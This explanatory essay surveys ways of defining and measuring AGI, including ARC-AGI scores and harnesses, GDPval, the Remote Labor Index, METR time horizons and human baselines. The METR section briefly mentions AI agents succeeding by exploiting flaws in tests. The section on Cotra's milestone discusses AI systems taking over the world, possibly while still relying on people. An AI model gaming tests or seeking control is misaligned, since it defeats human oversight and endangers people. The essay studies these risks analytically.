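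For Chollet, generalization is difficult when the simplest rule that fits the training examples does not work well enough on new ones. He illustrates this with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true", so one of the simplest rules that fits is "true if above zero". That rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labeled it correctly.

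Suppose two systems learn the same task to the same level, and *GD* is 0.6 for both (the numbers are invented). The first had priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so its fraction is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second had priors of 0.3 and needed experience of 0.5, so its fraction is 0.6 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.75. They are equally skilled at the task, but the first is more than twice as intelligent by this measure. A system with the whole solution built in has a *GD* of about zero, so it scores about zero however well it performs.

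Chollet attributes skill to the finished program and intelligence to the process that produced it. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. His formula depends on the same incomputable program lengths as Legg and Hutter's, and he meant it mainly as a guide to designing tests.

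### From the formula to grid puzzles

He designed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of colored grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

Chollet tried to control *P*, *E* and *GD* through the test's design instead of calculating them. The tasks assume only core knowledge, so wide reading should not help. Core knowledge is what some developmental psychologists think people are born knowing about objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry. Three examples provide little experience. Every task has its own rule, and some tasks stay private, so developers should not be able to prepare for them. If these controls work, the score can simply be the percentage of tasks solved.

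*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the first version stayed below 20% for about five years, until 2024. OpenAI's o1 and o3, early models that reasoned at length before answering, then made the breakthrough. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the format but took people about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. The best commercial model scored 37.6% on it that December (ARC Prize, 2025). By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2% on the second version and 98.5% on the first, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

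Practice on similar puzzles probably accounts for some of the rise in scores. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. That is the correct color code for ARC puzzles, but the prompt had mentioned neither the puzzles nor the code. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones. In Chollet's terms, this raises the priors and lowers the generalization difficulty, so the same score indicates less intelligence. ARC Prize could not tell whether developers had trained models this way deliberately, or how much it had helped.

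### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, replacing the puzzles with games. The puzzles came with examples, but a player in an unfamiliar game has to look for information. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or what counts as winning. Nothing changes between moves, so reflexes do not matter. The designers banned letters, digits, pictures of recognizable things such as flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that serves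 as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. To rule out luck, the designers ran a million random moves and required that these solve no level after the tutorial.

Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practicing on the public ones should help little.

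For each level that a system completes, the score is:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the system took. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A cap slightly above the human level keeps a single shortcut from distorting the result. Uncompleted levels score zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A system that matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and completes no more levels scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25% for that game. The final score is the average over all the games.

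The number of actions takes the place of experience in Chollet's formula, because each action gives the player a chance to see how the game responds. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system can compute for any length of time between actions without losing points.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. On that basis, ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not finish them all. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The baseline for each level is roughly the median among those who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

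### From under 1% to 100%

No leading model scored above 0.5% at launch. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In the 160 replays it analyzed, the models often identified what an action did without working out how it helped, or mistook the game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5, for example, took one game for Breakout. Sometimes a model won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character, and it never completed the second level.

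Scores rose in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) then reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's researchers thought Sol's score was suspiciously low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to ARC Prize's harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest entries. As a result, Sol had to work out the game again at every move.

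OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarized old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. Some of the failures to learn that ARC Prize described in May may therefore have come from the harness rather than the models.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the 55 games it reserves for commercial models. The standard harness carried forward only the notes that Astra chose to write. The "Provider Adapter" preserved its reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort:

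| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra used actions efficiently, but its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

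More reasoning generally helped Astra with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. Astra probably spent much of its effort in the standard runs recovering an understanding that the adapter would have preserved. Consistent with this, when Astra solved a game with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had instead expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

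Other models soon caught up. ARC Prize's results list Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts scores from either harness, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score required the adapter. Many smaller models remain far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model that does well on the puzzles evidently may still do badly on the games.

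### Whether memory software is part of the system

Astra's two best scores are 37 points apart, even though both used the same model. Astra therefore meets or misses a condition such as "at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3" depending on whether the memory software counts as part of the system.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness partly on grounds of fairness, telling The Decoder that models are comparable only if every provider's model runs with the same settings. It also worries that a model can get credit for human intelligence built into its harness. To show this, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. In a more realistic case, researchers at Duke University built a harness using three public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. NVIDIA (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% inside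 its agent system, AVO, and 30% alone. But the 100% was on the public games, which are easier and which any designer can study.

These objections apply much less to the adapter, which contains no advice about the games. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to carry their reasoning forward and deploys them that way in its products, so the standard harness tests them under conditions they do not normally work in. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking, and nobody knows how they would have scored if they had lost every thought after each move and kept only their notes. The adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, though the standard harness may still be better for comparing models with one another.

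ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* similarly distinguishes the assembled system that scored 99.9% from the model that OpenAI sells. But TNW notes that the adapter uses documented features available to any developer, so a customer can build much the same system by turning them on.

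In Chollet's formula, priors include any relevant information the system contains at the start, including the contents of the harness if it is part of the system. General memory software contains almost nothing about any particular game, so it adds little to the priors. A harness full of strategies for ARC games adds a lot, which lowers the measured intelligence. This suggests that a tester can include the memory software without giving the system much of an unearned advantage. Burnell and colleagues' advice to test the whole system also supports including it.

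Some cases are still hard to classify. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. Astra devised these tools itself, but the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that is built on an open model and saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without internet access. Frieder credits the score to many complementary design and training choices, so some of the ingenuity behind it was human.

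Any quoted score should be accompanied by the harness used to obtain it. News outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement in two months. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

### Why a full score does not prove AGI

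ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, and it had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove that a system is AGI. Learning to play the games differs from learning to run a household or a laboratory because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect.

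The action count is also limited evidence of how a system learns. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that a system can match human efficiency without forming the same abstractions or revising the same hypotheses as humans. It is also hard to know whether a system was trained for the games. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems prepared specially for them, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models, and a developer could generate practice games much as it could practice puzzles.

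Chollet has proposed a different sign of AGI, which is that people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single test can establish this. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 showed that such tasks existed in March, but a full score would show only that these particular games are no longer among them. Even if designers stopped finding new ones, they might just have run out of ideas. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Ordinary people do not find either easy, so a benchmark built on them would no longer measure the gap Chollet described.

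## Conditions based on work

Conditions based on work use tasks that people are paid to do, unlike tests based on unfamiliar games, which are hard for developers to prepare a system for. The best-known version is the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To check whether a system meets this definition, an evaluator would list the work, run the system and count the tasks on which it outperforms humans, but would first have to decide how to interpret each phrase.

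### OpenAI's definition, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" doesn't specify how much human help is allowed. Someone who gives a system a job usually writes instructions, answers questions and checks the result. If a system drafts good contracts but a lawyer still has to read every clause, it saves the lawyer time, but it is debatable whether it does the work autonomously. The definition also uses the plural "systems". Read literally, it would cover a few hundred separate programs that each did one occupation well and nothing else, which is not what people usually mean by general intelligence.

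"Outperform humans" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A translation that arrives in seconds and costs a cent is better than a professional's on speed and cost, even if its quality is slightly worse. The phrase also doesn't specify which tools the humans have. An accountant who uses an AI assistant is harder to outperform than one who doesn't, so better AI can raise the standard that AI has to meet.

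"Most" presumably means more than half, but that could be more than half of all tasks, working hours, jobs or wages. These measures can give different answers for the same system, because some jobs pay far more than others, and a system may be able to do most of a job but not all of it.

"Economically valuable work" probably means paid work, which would exclude parents looking after their own children but include a nanny doing the same things. The charter does not exclude physical labor. If nursing and plumbing count, a system without capable robots has to make up for those jobs with other kinds of work.

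Work also changes over time. Farming employed most American workers in 1800, but machines now do most of what farmhands did then, and people have moved on to other jobs. If an evaluator uses a fixed list, such as the work people did in 2018, when OpenAI published the charter, a system could eventually outperform humans at most of it. If the evaluator instead updates the list to include only what people are still paid to do, each task that employers hand over to machines drops off, and the system may never seem to get much closer to outperforming humans at most of the list.

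OpenAI does not seem to be making the wording more exact. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. In April 2026, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* reported that the company's new principles put less emphasis on AGI than the charter had.

### One system, several verdicts

Suppose an economy has 100 workers in four occupations, and they all work the same number of hours. An evaluator finds out what share of those hours goes to tasks that a new system does better than the workers.

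| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Share of hours on tasks the system does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 30 | $30 | 90% |
| Call center staff | 30 | $20 | 80% |
| Nurses | 25 | $50 | 20% |
| Electricians | 15 | $60 | 10% |

The system outperforms humans at 57.5% of the work when work is measured by hours, so it is AGI by this measure. The share falls to about 45% when work is measured by wages, because nurses and electricians earn more, so the system is then not AGI. It scores zero when only whole occupations count, because it cannot do everything in any of them. If the evaluator excludes nursing and electrical work as physical jobs, the system reaches 86% even by wages.

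Suppose employers then give the system every task it does better than humans, and workers spend all their time on the rest. On an updated list of the work humans do, the system outperforms them at none of it, even though the system has not become worse and the economy may be producing far more than before.

### Tests built from paid work

*GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) describes OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which is much closer to a count by tasks. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, or about 30 per occupation. The occupations come from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and they include editors, social workers, concierges and police supervisors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks that represent their work. Graders compare the system's finished product with a professional's and decide which is better, or call a tie.

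The usual score is the share of comparisons that the system wins or ties, which slightly favors the system. If graders called a fifth of the comparisons ties, a system exactly as good as the professionals would win 40%, tie 20% and score 60%. A system can therefore score a little above 50% while losing more often than it wins.

GPT-4o scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, and the best model in a later set of results scored about 74%. These scores measure how a model's finished work on a task compares with a professional's, so 70.9% does not mean GPT-5.2 could do 70.9% of anyone's job. OpenAI accepts the benchmark is limited and plans to cover more industries and more interactive work.

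The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from real, complete freelance projects in areas such as architecture, data analysis, game development and video animation. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 domains, which took professionals over 6,000 hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* values them at $144,000 in total and says that 358 verified freelancers supplied them. The average project therefore took over 25 hours and was worth $600.

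An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools and take many steps by itself, has to complete each project from start to finish. Human evaluators compare the result with the work of a paid professional. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's November 2026 release post for Claude Fable 5.2 reported that the model scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects.

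| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of the increase comes from better harnesses, the software that supports a model. The Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 stronger harnesses than it gave earlier systems, so the increase does not measure progress in the models alone.

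GPT-5.2 passes by one count and fails by another. It won or tied more than two thirds of its comparisons on GDPval but met the professional standard on only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. The size of the assignments probably explains some of the gap, because one bad component can make an otherwise excellent project fail. The tests also cover different kinds of work, with a lot of design, animation and other visual work among the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. It is hard to tell how much each difference contributed.

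Neither test measures "most economically valuable work" in the charter's sense. GDPval covers far more of the economy than the Remote Labor Index, but it samples tasks rather than whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index covers complete projects, but only the kind a client would send to a freelancer online. Its automation rate also weights every project equally, so a system that did only the small projects could have a high rate and still do little of the total work.

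### Measuring work by its length

Another way to break up work is by how long it takes people. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed replacing the yes-or-no question of AGI with a scale. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task.

A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognizing objects or answering trivia questions. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short text, and a one-hour AGI would have to sit exams and do most of the individual tasks in office jobs, such as diagnosing a patient. A one-month AGI would have to found startups and supervise large projects. A one-year AGI would have to beat humans at practically everything. Some projects take people longer than a year, but Ngo thought they could almost always be split into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole.

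He chose time because he expected long tasks to be especially hard for AI. A system has to stay coherent throughout, and the longer it works, the further it gets from the situations it was trained on. Long tasks also take more computation and more calendar time to train on. In 2023 he thought existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs.

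Ngo's definition is still hard to measure because it contains "most" twice and nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has developed a narrower version that it can measure, called the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long they take people. The horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully.

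METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. They take people from about a second to more than 20 hours, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Each task has to be a connected piece of work. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour math problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split up the problems.

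METR then measures how long the tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals who average about five years' relevant experience and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to unusually slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. METR uses estimates where it has no reliable times. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

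Each AI system attempts each task several times, and METR checks for successes that came from exploiting a flaw in the test. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. For each system, the fitting procedure chooses the *h* and β that best match the curve to that system's results. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

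To find the 80% horizon, set *p* to 0.8. Then (*t* / *h*)^β must equal 1/4, so

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's results imply a β of about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is (1/4)^(1/β), or about 0.1, times as long, which is about 1 hour 10 minutes. The proportional drop from the 50% to the 80% horizon was somewhat smaller for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quoted METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

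An employer might well want 99% reliability. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to that level lowers its horizon to about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more very short tasks, and the results would depend heavily on the method and on any broken tasks. The 20-second figure therefore mainly shows that the curve should not be extended that far, but it also illustrates that a 12-hour horizon does not mean dependable work on all shorter tasks.

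The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If an employer could identify the tasks on which it always succeeds, the system would be more useful than its 80% horizon suggests.

### How far to trust a horizon

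The estimates have risen quickly, and so has the uncertainty about them. The first five rows below are from METR's January 2026 revision. The last row is METR's March estimate, with the 95% confidence interval given in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
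| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer here than in METR's original estimate, mainly because METR changed its set of tasks. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about 20%, so the figures here for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high.

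In January, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 131 days across models since 2023. That month, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After seeing the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 in March, she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative, although she did not take the estimate literally.

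In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

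Near the upper limit, better performance can lower a model's estimated 50% horizon. METR changed the results for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its performance was now strictly better. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower and so raised its predictions for very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

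The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. METR says the tasks chosen often make a difference of a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the public tasks, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The same proportional increase in human time may also not bring the same increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold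 increases.

The growth rate looks more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Whether an AI meets a condition such as "a 50% horizon of at least one working week" could therefore depend on statistical choices, even if everyone agreed on how fast AI was improving.

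### Whether tasks add up to a job

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The usual objection is that a job is more than a list of tasks. An employee also decides which tasks need doing, remembers what a client said last month, and notices when the instructions make no sense.

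METR largely agrees, and says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. METR times people who are new to the task, so an eight-hour task is one that a new hire or contractor could do in eight hours. Someone who knows the project might need much less time. The tasks also come mostly from a few technical fields, and they are "cleaner" than most work, which involves other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

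Making the tasks longer doesn't fully solve this. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that most tasks that take people 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained. Test designers can either choose the unusual long tasks that are self-contained, or include the surrounding context and give up some control over the test.

METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI also tested six recent models on its own work and found that none met its standard for employees.

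*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the horizons predicted from the models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The predictions extrapolate METR's results, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. But a gap that large would be hard to explain if clean tasks and ordinary work were equally difficult.

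The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence on the other side. Its projects are complete commissions that clients paid for, and evaluators judge the results by a professional standard. The best automation rate has risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which would be surprising if AI could do only small, well-defined parts of a project. However, freelance projects are easier for AI than most jobs in one respect, because the client has already written down what an outsider needs to know. METR has found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, though the time horizons differ greatly between fields.

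Much of the disagreement is about whether one can split a job into pieces without losing something. Ngo thought this was almost always possible for projects longer than a year. Even when it is possible, errors accumulate. If a job has ten steps that each depend on the one before, and each attempt at a step has an independent 80% chance of success, a system finishes the whole job correctly only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If it notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, its chance per step rises to 96% and its chance of finishing correctly to about 66%. A whole project tests whether a system notices its own failures, which a list of tasks usually doesn't.

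A system that does most of the tasks in a job may change the job rather than take it over. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, said of the GDPval results that people could use the models to "offload some of their work" and do more valuable things. If work is measured by counting tasks, models used this way could eventually meet the charter's definition even if every worker stayed employed.

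### Cotra's alternative to a list of tasks

In late 2025 or early 2026, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argued that AGI had more or less arrived with Claude Opus 4.5, and that the model at least satisfied the charter's wording. Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She argued that Opus 4.5 could not do some useful mental work that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She thought it still lacked some basic abilities, including learning on the job and flexible long-term memory.

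She did not think the question "do we have AGI already?" was worth much argument. Current models are already fairly general and fairly intelligent, so it is easy to define the term loosely enough to include them. People also interpret phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" very differently. Two people could agree that AGI had arrived and still expect completely different things from the next ten years.

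Cotra argued for clearer milestones, chosen according to what the forecaster wants to know. She is interested in whether AI systems could take over the world, so she proposed a completely self-sufficient AI population as a milestone. This means a set of AI systems, with the machines and buildings they need, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

To keep running, the AI systems would need robots that could maintain power plants, data centers and one another. At first the AI systems might make more copies of themselves by using their existing chips more efficiently. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers, and build more data centers and power plants. They would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and prepare for disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which would require new science.

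AI systems do not meet the milestone if they can do everything except repair the machines that make chips and cannot find a way around the problem. Nobody therefore has to decide what "most" means or how to weight tasks. The milestone includes physical work, and any task left off the list still counts if survival depends on it. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin had proposed a similar definition of AGI, but Cotra's also depends on deployment. AI systems that could run power plants would not qualify if humans still ran the plants and there were too few robots to take over.

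Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations within a couple of years of being able to, despite regulation, habit and physical obstacles. Anyone who expects a much longer delay has a real disagreement with her about the future.

She thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Many people who think AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd. She sees this disagreement as a reason to prefer her milestone, since the word "AGI" hides it.

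The milestone relates fairly directly to her purpose, because AI systems that killed every human before they could maintain themselves would soon shut down too. However, they might take control while still relying on people for physical work, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before adopting safety measures. The milestone is of little use to an employer, because AI could take over a lot of office work long before robots can maintain a power grid.

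It would be hard to know when the milestone had arrived, since nobody can test it by removing all the humans. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, many robots are at work, and a few people still do occasional tasks. Observers could count those people but might not know whether the AI systems could manage without them.

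## Setting thresholds and choosing the human baseline

Cotra's self-sufficient AI population doesn't have to match anyone's performance. Most other conditions for AGI compare a system with people, often using the phrase "human-level", which by itself gives a tester nothing to measure against. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects that people differ too much in ability, education, culture and access to tools for "human" to be a reference point, and concludes that the phrase cannot define AGI. That seems too strong, because a tester can always pick a group of people and measure them. But the tester then has to state four things:

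- which people are in the group
- how high among them the system must score, such as the median or the 99th percentile
- what time, tools and pay the people get
- how consistently the system must reach that level

It is hard to decide which tools the human baseline should include. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) note in *Position* that comparing a self-driving car with someone who drives without any modern safety aids would not be very informative, because the realistic alternative to the car is a driver who has some. But there must be some limit on tools. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that people could in principle match any superintelligence by building one first and giving it the task. To rule this out, the paper compares AGI with today's individuals, and superintelligence with large groups of experts who have only the technology of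 2010.

Consistency can change a result just as much. Majumdar suggests scoring a system by the level it reaches on all but a small share of tasks. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on eight tasks out of ten and 0.2 on the other two, for an average of 0.76. Its score is 0.9 if the tester ignores the worst 20% of tasks, but 0.2 if the tester ignores only the worst 10%. Results can also vary between attempts at the same task, which is why METR states a success rate with its time horizons.

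### Four comparison groups

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a "well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary education (equivalent to an American high school diploma). They want to include a wide range of human ability but also to predict how systems will do in real situations, which often require knowledge from formal education.

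Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so the comparison group differs for each task. For example, they would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

Barnett (2020) wrote a question for the forecasting website Metaculus about when general AI will arrive. A copy on Manifold, another forecasting site, is titled *When will the first general AI system be devised* and gives the baseline as tasks "all completable by at least some humans".

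| Proposal | Comparison group | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adults | Match or exceed them |
| Burnell and colleagues | Representative adults with upper secondary education | None fixed; they report a percentile for each faculty |
| Morris and colleagues | Adults who have the skill | 50th, 90th or 99th percentile, depending on the level |
| Metaculus question | At least some humans | Complete every task |

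"At least some humans" can be the strictest baseline, although it sounds like the most lenient. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that some people could solve essentially every task in ARC-AGI-2, yet only 62% of 13,405 human attempts succeeded. A system would need to score 62% to match the average attempt, but nearly 100% to do whatever some human can do. Different people may also complete different tasks, so a single system might have to do a combination of things that no single person can.

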